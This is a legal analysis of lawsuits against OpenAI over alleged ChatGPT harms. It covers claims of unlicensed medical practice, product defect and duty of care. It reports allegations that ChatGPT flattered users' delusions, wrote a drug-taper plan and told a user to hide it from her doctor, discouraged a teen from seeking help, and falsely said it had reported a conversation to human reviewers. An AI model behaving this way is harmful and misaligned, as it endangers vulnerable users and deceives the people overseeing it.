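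Winters's lawyers mention this exemption but seem to have made a drafting error. They write that OpenAI "did not" recommend stopping prescribed drugs or willfully diagnose and treat someone in dangerous circumstances. Taken literally, that would help OpenAI qualify for the exemption. They presumably meant that OpenAI did do these things, and they could correct the error in an amended complaint.

The tests suggest a way to avoid making every personal answer about health a potential crime. A judge could exempt general information and apply section 2052 where a chatbot diagnoses a particular user or replaces a doctor's treatment plan. Wan's parents would have the best chance under such a rule.

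### How three suits plead the claim

Turner-Scott v. OpenAI came first. Samuel Nelson, a 19-year-old student at the University of California, Merced, died of an accidental overdose on May 31, 2025. According to Bloomberg Law, his parents, Leila Turner-Scott and Angus Scott, allege that ChatGPT "engaged in the unlicensed practice of medicine" by recommending doses. They are also suing for defective design, failure to warn and negligence.

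The licensing claim is difficult on these facts. Daily Journal's *Parents sue OpenAI, claim ChatGPT encouraged drug use* reports that the parents describe the chatbot both as an unlicensed medical adviser and as a "drug coach" that helped their son achieve stronger highs. Section 2052 concerns the treatment of an ailment or other condition, and someone who advises on recreational drug use is not obviously treating one. The parents have a better argument about the last conversation, because judging whether someone needs urgent care is much closer to medicine. In Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*, their lawyers say that ChatGPT failed to recognize physical signs that Nelson was dying and did not recommend medical help.

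The family's lawyers also argue that a doctor who gave the same advice would face severe legal consequences. That may be true, but a licensed doctor would face them for malpractice, not for violating section 2052. The comparison supports the claim that the advice was careless more than the claim that OpenAI needed a license.

Winters's lawyers plead the theory most fully. Like Michael Lines's lawyers, they base a separate negligence claim on the licensing law, and they also cite it in their UCL claim.

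Wan's parents filed the latest of the three suits. Wan was a 31-year-old software engineer at Amazon (Colliander, 2026, *Föräldrar stämmer OpenAI*). After learning that her job was being eliminated, she feared that her trouble with memory and speech would hurt her chances of finding work, according to WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman’s death* (2026). She asked ChatGPT to help her reduce her epilepsy medication. Her parents allege that it wrote a schedule of about 25 days, later sped it up, and described her seizures and other symptoms as part of recovery.

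The New York Times found in her chat logs that she raised concerns about the taper at least 158 times, according to WPXI. ChatGPT sometimes told her to consult and trust her doctors, but usually did not. Her parents say it once advised her not to tell her doctor about the plan. If the logs confirm this, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that the chatbot was only supplementing her medical care. The medical examiner gave the cause of death as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, which does not by itself establish that the taper contributed.

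The table compares the licensing claims. The medical acts are allegations.

| Suit | Alleged medical act | How the plaintiffs use licensing law | User's home state | Order they want |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turner-Scott | Recommended drug doses; did not recognize an emergency | UCL; AB 489 | California | Pause health-related products |
| Winters | Diagnosed dysautonomia; wrote a recovery plan; advised on drugs | Negligence per se; UCL; AB 489 | Florida | Refuse diagnosis and treatment requests; destroy GPT-4o; pause health products |
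| Wan | Wrote and revised a schedule for stopping a prescribed drug | Unlawful practice of medicine; exact route unclear | Washington | Unclear |

### AB 489 and conversations before 2026

California also has a newer law, AB 489, which took effect on January 1, 2026, and added section 4999.9 to the Business and Professions Code. It lets the state enforce existing restrictions on the unlicensed use of titles such as "M.D." against companies that develop or deploy AI systems. It also forbids any term or phrase in an AI system's advertising or functions that implies a licensed human is providing the care or advice.

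AB 489 restricts how a chatbot presents itself but does not ban it from giving medical advice. A chatbot that introduced itself as a doctor would probably violate the law even if its advice were excellent, but it could give terrible advice without a violation if it plainly identified itself as software.

Pennsylvania has sued Character.AI under the state's medical licensing law, over conduct closer to what AB 489 targets. The state alleges that the company's chatbots posed as licensed professionals and that one made up a license number, according to ArentFox Schiff.

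Winters's allegations are less direct. His lawyers say that ChatGPT assessed his condition with the "authority and confidence of a medical professional" and used his earlier messages as a doctor would use a patient's history. Neither example includes a title, a license number or a claim to be human. A judge would have to accept that a confident tone and the use of earlier messages can imply a medical license.

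AB 489 also took effect after most of the known conversations. California courts presume that a new statute applies only to later conduct unless legislators clearly provided otherwise. Nelson died seven months before AB 489 took effect, Winters had his medical emergency in July 2025, and Rosenthal was hospitalized that year as well. Winters's lawyers acknowledge the effective date in their complaint but do not explain how OpenAI could have violated the law the summer before.

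The plaintiffs could argue that AB 489 merely clarified rules that already applied to AI, since courts sometimes apply a clarifying statute to earlier events. This is difficult to argue because AB 489 provides that the older restrictions "shall be enforceable" against AI developers, which seems to change the law. OpenAI could also argue that legislators considered medical chatbots and chose to forbid only impersonation. The plaintiffs would answer that adding a rule about impersonation did not repeal the existing rule about diagnosis.

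The law could still affect older cases. A court order concerns future conduct, so a judge could consider AB 489 when deciding what OpenAI must do now. Winters's lawyers also cite the law as evidence of California's public policy, to support their argument that OpenAI's practices were "unfair" under the UCL.

Wan's case probably has better timing. She died on February 12, 2026, and the schedule reportedly covered about 25 days, so at least some of the conversations likely date from January or February. The logs would show the exact dates. Her parents would still need to find a message that implied a licensed human was advising her.

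### OpenAI's statements and ChatGPT Health

OpenAI says ChatGPT is not intended to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026). Its spokesman Drew Pusateri made the same point in a statement about Winters's suit, which Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA* (2026) also reproduces. According to Winters's lawyers, OpenAI revised its usage policies in October 2025 to forbid the use of its products for personalized medical advice without a licensed professional's involvement.

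OpenAI has also promoted ChatGPT for help with health. In January 2026, less than three months after the policy change, it launched ChatGPT Health, a version for medical questions. The company said it was meant "to support, not replace, medical care," and has called improving human health one of the "defining impacts" of advanced AI. According to ArentFox Schiff, in May OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 Instant, a new model with 71% fewer factual problems in health answers, and said that more than 260 physicians had contributed.

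The two positions are partly compatible. A company can sell a blood pressure monitor without claiming to replace doctors, and a chatbot might help a patient prepare for an appointment or understand a test result. OpenAI's statements are harder to reconcile with a chatbot that writes a treatment plan and discourages the user from seeing a doctor, as Winters and Wan's parents allege ChatGPT did.

Under section 2052, the disclaimers help OpenAI most against an accusation that it advertised itself as practicing medicine. They help less against the accusation that ChatGPT actually diagnosed someone, because that part of the statute depends on conduct. An unlicensed man who examined patients every day could not avoid the law by posting a sign that he was no substitute for a doctor. Whether a disclaimer made a user's reliance unreasonable is a separate issue of causation and the user's own responsibility.

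ChatGPT Health did not exist when Nelson, Winters and Rosenthal were injured, so it cannot have caused their injuries, but it matters to the request for a court-ordered pause. Winters's lawyers support that request with a study in which researchers gave ChatGPT Health 60 medical scenarios written by clinicians and varied the circumstances to produce 960 responses. In more than half of the emergencies, the program recommended care that was not urgent enough. The study is better evidence about the product than one user's experience, although written scenarios cannot show how often real patients come to harm.

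The lawyers also say OpenAI built ChatGPT Health on the architecture of GPT-4o, the model Winters used. They will need technical evidence for that, because OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT the month after ChatGPT Health launched and has since released newer models. A judge deciding whether to suspend a health product would want to know how it performs now.

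## Whether ChatGPT is a defective product

The licensing claim covers only conversations in which ChatGPT allegedly acted as a doctor or therapist. Most plaintiffs also claim that OpenAI sold a defective product. This claim is broader because it could apply to any conversation that harmed a user, including one about mathematics or religion.

### Why the plaintiffs call ChatGPT a product

Under California's strict liability rule, a company that sells a defective product is liable for the injuries the defect causes, even if the company was careful. A buyer injured when a ladder collapses, for example, must show that the ladder's design was defective and caused the fall, but doesn't have to show that the engineers did poor work. California's courts adopted the rule partly because manufacturers can absorb the cost of injuries more easily than their customers can.

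Strict liability generally does not cover services, so a patient injured in an operation has to prove that the surgeon was careless. It does not cover ideas either. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after they relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms and ate a poisonous kind. A federal appeals court refused to hold the publisher strictly liable because the alleged defect was in the book's information, not its paper and binding. The judges distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them much like a compass. They suggested that software might be another exception if it fails to work as designed.

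ChatGPT resembles both the encyclopedia and the charts in some ways. OpenAI supplies the same model to a mass market and sells subscriptions to it, as a manufacturer might. But the model runs on OpenAI's computers, changes often and writes a different answer for each user. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a law journal article, notes that courts have typically viewed software as a service.

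The San Francisco Focal reports that OpenAI has likewise argued in the coordinated cases that ChatGPT is a service, and calls this a central question before Judge Ethan Schulman. In three federal suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, the company argued that ChatGPT can't be considered a product, "much less a defective one," in the words of Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

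George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) notes that calling a chatbot a product brings in a developed body of law that some consider "highly punitive." Social Media Victims Law Center, which represents plaintiffs, says in *Lawsuits Accuse ChatGPT of Emotional Manipulation* (2025) that it uses product liability to make technology companies put safety at the center of their economic decisions.

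### How California decides that a product is defective

In California, a plaintiff can prove a design defect under either of two tests. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Jurors can apply this test from their own experience, without expert testimony about what consumers expect.

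In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), a case about how a car's wheel assembly behaved in a crash, the California Supreme Court held that the test is unsuitable when everyday experience gives people no idea how safe a design should be. OpenAI can argue that few jurors know how safely a language model should perform after hundreds of hours of conversation. The plaintiffs can answer that people can expect a model not to tell a deluded person he is sane without understanding how OpenAI trains it.

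The other test weighs risks against benefits. Jurors consider how severe and how likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost and what users would have lost. Once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the benefits outweighed the risks. In an ordinary negligence case, the burden of proof would stay with the plaintiff.

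OpenAI could not meet that burden just by showing that ChatGPT is useful. Jurors would compare the design with a safer version of the same product, so OpenAI would have to defend particular features, such as a model's tendency to agree with users. That is harder than defending chatbots in general, especially if the safer version would have worked just as well for tasks such as writing emails.

A product with a sound design can still be defective if the maker fails to warn of a risk. To win on that claim, a plaintiff must prove that:

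1. OpenAI knew of the risk, or could have known of it from the scientific knowledge available at the time.
2. The risk was a substantial danger to people who used ChatGPT in a foreseeable way.
3. Ordinary users would not have recognized it.
4. OpenAI did not warn of it adequately.
5. The lack of a warning was a substantial factor in the harm, meaning that it contributed more than trivially.

Plaintiffs usually add claims for negligent design and negligent failure to warn, which can survive even if a judge decides that ChatGPT is not a product.

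### Allan Brooks and the theory of numbers

Allan Brooks, a 48-year-old from Ontario who founded a recruiting business, had no history of mental illness. According to Tech Justice Law Project's *Allan Brooks v. OpenAI, Inc*, he asked ChatGPT in May 2025 to explain pi in simple terms. The conversation grew into a new theory of numbers, which ChatGPT named "chronoarithmics" and said could break the encryption that protects global payments. Brooks spent more than 300 hours on it in 21 days. With ChatGPT's help, he wrote to warn the US National Security Agency, the Canadian police and other bodies.

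Brooks allegedly asked for a reality check more than 50 times. When he asked whether he sounded delusional, ChatGPT replied, "Not even remotely crazy." When he said his brother thought he was manic, it told him he was neither manic nor delusional and offered to help him write a simplified explanation for his brother.

Brooks's lawyers blame ChatGPT's sycophancy, its humanlike manner, its follow-up questions and a memory feature that OpenAI turned on by default. They also have measurements from Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who ran OpenAI's own classifiers (programs that label messages) on one of Brooks's conversations. Of the more than 200 ChatGPT messages in it, the classifiers flagged 83% for excessive validation and about 86% for unwavering agreement. Adler noted that the rate varied between conversations. Jurors would also need to know how often the classifiers flag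 messages in harmless conversations.

The lawyers propose a safer design in which ChatGPT would end conversations like this one, tell the user where to get help, or flag the messages for human review. They argue that OpenAI already had the means, since ChatGPT refuses to reproduce the text of copyrighted books. But refusing a request is different from ending a conversation, and a delusion is much harder to recognize than a request for a named book, because a sane amateur with an odd theory might write many of the same messages that Brooks did.

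A model that answered Brooks's 50 questions accurately would be a more modest alternative and would suit his case better. Brooks eventually got such an answer from Google's Gemini, which put the chance that his discoveries were real at close to zero. But Gemini answered without the weeks of earlier conversation. When The New York Times gave parts of the ChatGPT transcript to other chatbots to continue, including a version of Gemini, they responded much as ChatGPT had. OpenAI could use that result to argue that nobody knew how to build the safer version in early 2025. Brooks's lawyers could reply that an industry may share a defect, and that OpenAI could at least have started a fresh conversation after a set number of hours.

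The complaint also alleges that OpenAI should have warned users about psychological dependency, the limits of its safeguards and the special danger to vulnerable people. ChatGPT's short notice that it can make mistakes did not tell users that the model tends to agree with them, which is what Brooks most needed to know. OpenAI may respond that he already suspected this, because he once asked whether the chatbot was stuck in "some role playing loop," but his lawyers can point out that ChatGPT denied it.

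One alleged defect can be judged without settling any question of mathematics or psychiatry. After Brooks stopped believing in the theory, he asked ChatGPT to report itself to OpenAI. It told him that it had sent the conversation to human reviewers, which it could not do. If the logs confirm this, ChatGPT claimed to have a safety function that it lacked. An OpenAI support agent later wrote to Brooks that his experience showed "a critical failure in the safeguards." That statement helps his case, though the agent may not have investigated what went wrong.

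Brooks claims emotional harm and damage to his finances, career, reputation and relationships. His complaint does not describe a hospital stay. It says he lost "her job and apartment" and once calls him "Allan Madden," evidently because his lawyers reused text from Hannah Madden's case. They can correct these errors, but they will need evidence of Brooks's own losses.

### Hannah Madden and the divine messages

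Madden, a 32-year-old account manager at a technology company, began using ChatGPT for work in 2024. By June 2025 she was asking it about spirituality, according to Creative Collaboration's *Lawsuits allege ChatGPT led to suicide, psychosis* (2025), a blog's copy of a news report. ChatGPT allegedly answered in the voices of divine beings.

In Tech Justice Law's *Madden v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, Madden's lawyers say that ChatGPT convinced her that her friends were not real and that she was not human. It allegedly pushed her to leave her job, overdraw her bank account and max out her credit cards, and told her that divine forces would wipe out the debt. When police came to her home, it advised her to reject their help. She was deep in debt by the time she left involuntary psychiatric care.

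Her lawyers blame features much like those in Brooks's case. They say ChatGPT kept track of past conversations, mirrored her emotions, asked follow-up questions and responded with affection and flattery. She also describes role-play in which the model allegedly took on a divine identity and kept it while discussing real money and real police officers.

Madden's lawyers do not propose a safer design in their summary of her case, but the complaint they filed for Brooks on the same day faults OpenAI for not making ChatGPT refuse "delusional roleplay." Such refusals would have helped Madden more than Brooks. OpenAI could object that many people enjoy role-play in games and fiction. A narrower rule would keep most of that benefit by having ChatGPT drop the character when a user starts to make financial decisions on its advice.

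The general warnings in Brooks's complaint would presumably apply to Madden too. They would have had to reach her early, because a notice about dependency would probably mean little to someone who already believed a god was speaking to her. A warning that ChatGPT may speak as a supernatural being, and that nothing it says in that role is real, would have addressed the danger more directly.

Madden's case fits the consumer expectations test better than Brooks's. Brooks's lawyers say consumers would not expect a chatbot to give "detailed false instructions regarding finances," which sounds more like what happened to Madden. Jurors may find it hard to say how a chatbot should discuss an unfamiliar theory of numbers, but they would have less trouble judging one that told a woman to run up debts on the grounds that heaven would pay them.

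### What OpenAI knew and how it tested GPT-4o

Both plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of cutting short its safety tests. According to the Brooks complaint, Sam Altman learned in spring 2024 that Google planned to present its new Gemini model on May 14 and moved up the release of GPT-4o to May 13. Citing press reports, the lawyers say OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time. They quote an employee who said, "We basically failed at the process."

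OpenAI gave a different account in the GPT-4o system card, a safety report it published in August 2024. It said that more than 100 outside testers had worked on versions of the model from early March until late June. By that account, outside testing began two months before the model's public release and continued after it. A company spokesperson told The Washington Post in 2024 that OpenAI had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

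The two accounts may describe different tests. OpenAI's preparedness team, which looks for catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons, did most of the evaluation that employees called rushed. Another month of that work might not have revealed that the model would flatter a man about his theory of numbers. The plaintiffs therefore need to identify a test that would have found the problem.

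One plausible defect is that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, as OpenAI acknowledged in an August 2025 blog post. Brooks and Madden both had very long conversations with it. The plaintiffs' lawyers say that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, from the same month, suggests that the company had tested GPT-4o on harmful content with single prompts. GPT-4o received a perfect score for self-harm instructions under that method. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on conversations with several turns. Internal records would show whether it also ran longer tests on GPT-4o and did not publish them.

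OpenAI's 2024 system card also helps the plaintiffs' argument about warnings. In it, OpenAI reported that some early testers had used language suggesting an emotional bond with the model, and called for more study of emotional reliance. OpenAI would therefore find it difficult to argue that nobody could have known of the risk by May 2025.

The sycophantic update is further evidence of what the company knew. In posts on April 29 and May 2, 2025, OpenAI said it had released the update on April 25 and begun withdrawing it three days later. The changes included a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This weakened the main signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check." Brooks's lawyers quote this passage, so the two sides largely agree on what made the update sycophantic.

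The lawyers and OpenAI disagree about intent. The lawyers say OpenAI deliberately put users' immediate satisfaction ahead of safety and accuracy. OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial by itself and that the update had done well in tests, including a trial with a small number of users. It also admitted that some expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, that it had no specific test for sycophancy before release, and that releasing the update was the wrong decision. These admissions suggest carelessness more than a plan to manipulate people.

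The withdrawn update probably did not harm either plaintiff directly. Brooks asked about pi in May and Madden turned to spirituality by June, after OpenAI had returned to an earlier version. Their lawyers can argue that the earlier version was sycophantic too, but they will have to prove it from that version's messages. The update matters more to the failure-to-warn claim. In its May 2 post, OpenAI acknowledged that sycophancy could raise concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. It could have put the same warning inside ChatGPT that month, where Brooks might have seen it.

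Some of the complaint's other evidence of OpenAI's knowledge is less reliable. The lawyers cite "OpenAI's own research" for the finding that sycophantic chatbots make people more convinced they are right, but researchers at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon did that study. The complaint also defines ChatGPT's memory feature as a model's tendency to repeat its training data, which is a separate problem called memorization.

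Under strict liability, the jury judges the product rather than the company's conduct, so a design can be defective even after thorough testing. The dispute over testing matters more to the negligence claims. It is also relevant to punitive damages, for which Brooks and Madden would have to show that OpenAI consciously disregarded users' safety.

### Whether the defect lies in the words

OpenAI's best objection to the product claims is that words caused all of the alleged harm. A memory feature, for example, can injure someone only through the text the model writes with it. Brooks was misled by reading that his theory was revolutionary, much as the plaintiffs in *Winter* were misled by reading that a mushroom was safe. On this view, the lawyers have relabeled a complaint about false statements as one about design.

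The plaintiffs reply that their claims concern how OpenAI built the system. The San Francisco Focal quotes Matthew Bergman, whose firm represents many of them, as saying that the companies made "deliberate design decisions" to put emotional intimacy ahead of safety. Nobody at OpenAI chose the sentences that Brooks read, as an author does when writing an encyclopedia, but its staff chose the training signals, the default settings and the conditions under which a conversation would end.

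The reply works better for some features than for others. A lawyer can explain what is wrong with memory that is on by default, or with a chat that never ends, without quoting any message. Sycophancy is harder to separate from content, because showing that a model agrees too much requires showing what it agreed with. The plaintiffs' documents mix design and content. Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed over the suicide of Alice Carrier, blames OpenAI's "deliberate design decisions," but it opens with a title that GPT-4o wrote for a group of her chats.

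A judge could focus on whether the proposed remedy would require OpenAI to remove a particular idea. A time limit would apply equally to conversations on every subject. Training a model to disagree more often would affect what it writes but would not ban any subject or opinion. An order never to praise amateur theories of numbers would be a direct restriction on content, and the plaintiffs have not asked for one.

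### The rulings on social media

In October 2023, Judge Carolyn Kuhl of Los Angeles Superior Court ruled on a similar dispute about social media. Young users and their parents had sued the companies behind Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, alleging that features such as endless feeds and poorly timed notifications had caused addiction, eating disorders and self-harm. Ruling on the companies' demurrer, Kuhl dismissed the product liability claims because she held that the platforms were not "products" under that law. She let the negligence claims proceed because the plaintiffs had adequately alleged that design features, and not only the posts they saw, had harmed them.

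A federal judge in Oakland, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, took another approach a month later in a parallel group of suits. She asked how closely each feature resembled a tangible product and declined to decide whether a whole platform was one. She allowed some of the product claims to proceed, including those about weak parental controls and age checks.

In March 2026, jurors in the first trial before Judge Kuhl found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent and had failed to warn of the danger. They awarded a young woman $6 million, half of it in punitive damages. The verdict left the 2023 ruling in place but made it less important in practice, because it showed that a plaintiff could win a large award over software design without calling the software a product.

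The companies have continued to fight some cases and settle others. Meta's settlement with state attorneys general in August 2026 did not decide any point of law, but Bernard and Hendrix observe that many of the claims eight states brought against OpenAI in October echo the ones Meta had just resolved. As more test trials approached in California that autumn, the two sides disagreed about whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*. OpenAI may seek similar evidence about the lives of the people suing it.

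None of these decisions binds Judge Schulman. Brooks and Madden would lose their strict liability claims if he follows Judge Kuhl. They could still try to prove negligence, and the evidence about testing would then become more important. If he considers each feature separately, he might treat the memory setting as a product but not the text of the replies.

He could also find that ChatGPT is closer to a product than social media is. Other users post much of the material on a social network, whereas OpenAI's model generated every reply that Brooks and Madden complain of. The federal judge in the Character.AI case allowed product claims over a chatbot's design features. But a personal conversation may seem even less like a mass-produced object than a feed of videos does.

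### AB 316 and the autonomy defense

A newer California law, AB 316, in effect since January 1, 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI could not escape liability by arguing that GPT-4o called Brooks's theory revolutionary without any employee telling it to.

The law still allows other defenses. OpenAI can argue that something else caused the injury, that it could not have foreseen the harm or that another person was partly at fault. In practice, these defenses may be hard to separate from the one the law bars. An engineer could not testify that the model acted by itself and that OpenAI is therefore not responsible, but could testify that nobody in 2025 would have predicted such a reply. Jurors might hear much of the same evidence either way.

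AB 316 also does not make an AI system a product or give anyone a new right to sue. It adds little to a strict liability claim, because a carmaker has never been able to excuse defective brakes by saying they failed unpredictably. It will probably help plaintiffs more in negligence claims, where the company's control over the model is part of the dispute.

As with AB 489, the law on medical titles, it is unclear whether AB 316 applies, because Brooks and Madden had their conversations in 2025, before it took effect. Their lawyers could argue that the law regulates what a defendant may argue in court and so applies to any trial held now. OpenAI could respond that removing a defense changes the legal consequences of what it did in 2025. The dispute will matter only if OpenAI tries to use the defense, and its argument that ChatGPT is a service is stronger.

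## What OpenAI owed to users in crisis

The negligence claims can continue even if Judge Schulman decides that ChatGPT is a service. But before a jury can consider whether OpenAI was careless, a judge has to decide whether the company had a duty of care. That question is harder than usual because the users harmed themselves or other people.

### When a company must protect someone

In California, people and companies are generally responsible for injuries they cause through carelessness. But the law does not usually require them to rescue a stranger from a danger they did not create. A swimmer who ignores a drowning stranger is not liable for his death, even if saving him would have been easy.

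A defendant who creates the danger cannot rely on that rule. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered a prize to the first listener to reach a disc jockey driving around the city. Two teenagers raced to find him, and one forced another motorist off the road, killing him. The California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station because its contest had created the risk. The plaintiffs suing OpenAI similarly argue that ChatGPT helped cause the users' crises.

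A duty can also come from a special relationship, such as the one between a therapist and a patient. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a patient told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman, and later killed her. The court held that a therapist in that position must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim. Legislators later limited this duty to serious threats against someone the therapist can reasonably identify.

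OpenAI's best precedent is probably *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988). The parents of a 24-year-old who died by suicide sued the pastors who had counseled him, and the court held that counselors who weren't therapists had no duty to refer him to one. OpenAI can argue that a chatbot owes no more than a pastor does. The plaintiffs can answer that they object to what ChatGPT told users, not only to its failure to refer them. *Nally* would also help OpenAI less if a judge accepted the allegation in some of the licensing claims that ChatGPT acted as a therapist.

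### General risks and individual warnings

Judges and juries consider foreseeability at different levels of detail. In *Cabral v. Ralphs Grocery Co.* (2011), a truck driver stopped beside a freeway for a snack, and a motorist died after hitting the truck. The California Supreme Court explained that a judge deciding if a duty exists asks whether that general kind of conduct is likely enough to cause that kind of harm. The jury considers the particular facts when it decides whether the driver was careful enough.

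The general issue for OpenAI is whether it could foresee that ChatGPT would talk to suicidal or delusional people and make some of them worse. The plaintiffs have good evidence that it could. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Foundation* quotes Sam Altman as saying that many people use ChatGPT "as a therapist, a life coach" and that "we haven't figured that out yet." It also cites research that OpenAI published on March 21, 2025, a week before Lines attempted suicide. The research found that people who used ChatGPT for emotional expression tended to be lonelier, though lonely people may have been more likely to use it that way.

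In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that would be 560,000 and 1.2 million people, respectively. Lines's lawyers miscalculate the first figure as 800,000. OpenAI published these estimates months after most of the injuries, so the plaintiffs will need internal records to show what it had measured by early 2025.

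Warnings about a particular user are stronger evidence of carelessness, because OpenAI could have acted on them. But a company can "know" something in several ways. Its software may have scored a message for danger without any employee seeing it, the chatbot may have stored a fact in its memory, or an employee may have read a complaint. OpenAI can argue that only the last is knowledge in the ordinary sense. The plaintiffs can reply that a company that builds software to detect danger should not be allowed to ignore the results.

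### Two teenagers

Adam Raine's parents give the most detailed account of what OpenAI's software could detect. They filed an amended complaint on October 22, 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Relaxed Self-Harm Safeguards Before Suicide, Suit Says* (2025). In it, Edelson PC's *Matthew Raine and Maria Raine v. OpenAI, Inc*, their lawyers say the company's moderation system flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. Flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. ChatGPT's memory had also recorded that Adam was 16, and he had told the chatbot about several suicide attempts.

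It is not clear when the software produced these scores. The lawyers describe tracking in real time, but they also write about what an analysis of whole conversations "would have revealed." If the scores date from the time of the conversations, OpenAI had repeated warnings and did nothing. If the lawyers generated them later, the scores show only that OpenAI had a suitable tool. The tool also had limits. It gave Adam's last photograph, which showed preparations for his death, a score of 0% for self-harm risk.

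The parents say OpenAI should have ended these conversations and directed their son to sources of help. They also want age verification, parental consent and parental controls for minors, the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported. OpenAI responds, in part, that ChatGPT advised him more than a hundred times to consult crisis resources, according to the online encyclopedia entry *Raine v. OpenAI*.

But ChatGPT also allegedly told Adam that it was wise not to confide in his mother for now, and urged him not to leave a sign when he said he wanted someone to find it and try to stop him. These messages are his parents' best response to the rule about rescue, because they suggest that ChatGPT discouraged a rescue that might otherwise have happened.

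The lawyers also criticize OpenAI's written rules for the model. Guidelines from July 2022 told ChatGPT to refuse requests for content that promoted, encouraged or depicted self-harm. In May 2024, five days before releasing GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced them with the Model Spec, which told the model to offer crisis resources to people in distress, but not to "change or quit the conversation." In February 2025, OpenAI removed self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care with it instead.

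This is good evidence that OpenAI made a deliberate choice, but the lawyers seem to overstate the change. They say the 2022 rule required ChatGPT to refuse any discussion of suicide. The passage they quote is about requests for harmful content, and a teenager who says he feels hopeless isn't requesting any. The 2025 rules also said that the model must not encourage or enable self-harm, so OpenAI can argue that ChatGPT violated those rules.

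That argument would not help much if OpenAI could easily have discovered the violations. In results OpenAI published in August 2025, GPT-4o scored 100% for self-harm instructions on single prompts but 73.5% in longer conversations. The lawyers can argue that a careful company would have run the longer test before releasing the model.

The family of Mathias Habib, the 15-year-old from Lebanon, relies more on his age. Tech Justice Law says he had no history of mental health problems, and that ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. The police reportedly found no family or emotional cause for his death. His lawyers argue that OpenAI's safeguards were insufficient and that developing minds are not equipped for ChatGPT. They do not say that OpenAI's software detected any warning signs.

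If a judge accepts that argument, OpenAI would have to protect minors before they show any sign of distress. One way would be to check users' ages. Restricting the subject matter would be harder, because many teenagers study pessimistic philosophers at school without coming to harm.

### An adult with no known diagnosis

A duty based on age would not help the parents of Zane Shamblin, who was 23. They allege that ChatGPT caused his mental illness as well as his suicide, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). Public accounts of the suit mention no diagnosis that he shared with the chatbot.

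The alleged warning was in the conversation itself, so OpenAI would not have needed Shamblin's medical history to recognize the danger. Tech Justice Law says that ChatGPT repeatedly asked him whether it was time yet. At about 4 a.m. on the day he died, he indicated that it was. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* quotes the chatbot's reply, which contained praise and a farewell.

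OpenAI can argue that adults should be free to discuss death without a company intervening. That is a good reason not to interrupt someone who is grieving or writing a novel, but it does not justify a chatbot encouraging a man who says he is about to die.

### An adult who disclosed bipolar disorder

Doctors diagnosed Michael Lines, who is 34, with bipolar disorder in 2024, and by that fall he had told GPT-4o about the diagnosis and his medication. On March 1, 2025, he told it he believed he was "the son of man." He also worried that he was "in a crazy delusion," and GPT-4o described his experience as a possible divine calling.

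His lawyers say OpenAI should have flagged the combination of a known diagnosis, weeks of grandiose claims and, later, suicidal statements. They cite research that religious delusions occur in roughly 15% to 33% of manic episodes. Flagging that combination is more reasonable than flagging everyone who mentions bipolar disorder, which affects about 3% of American adults, most of whom are not in crisis at any given time.

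The disclosure matters because the same message can mean different things from different people. In February, Lines asked whether "son of man" refers to Christ, which a theology student might also ask. When a user with bipolar disorder then says that the phrase describes him, a careful listener would suspect mania. OpenAI may respond that its software was not a clinician and could not reliably make that inference. Lines's lawyers can point out that GPT-4o retained enough information about him to personalize its replies.

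In his last messages before he lost consciousness, Lines indicated that he had already acted, and ChatGPT allegedly told him he was "in control of the next step." By then, even a basic safeguard should have made ChatGPT tell him to call for emergency help. A jury could find the reply it allegedly gave careless without deciding how well a chatbot can recognize mania.

### Danger to other people

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* describes two resulting lawsuits. First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued in state court, and Emily Lyons sued in federal court on behalf of Soelberg's estate. Both plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT strengthened his delusions. According to the federal complaint, ChatGPT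 told him that he was not crazy and convinced him that his mother was trying to kill him.

The two estates' claims depend on different duties. Lyons argues that OpenAI had a duty to protect a user from himself, while the bank has to show that OpenAI owed a duty to a woman who was not the user in the conversations at issue. A federal judge relied on a similar distinction in April 2026 when he let Lyons's suit continue alongside the bank's.

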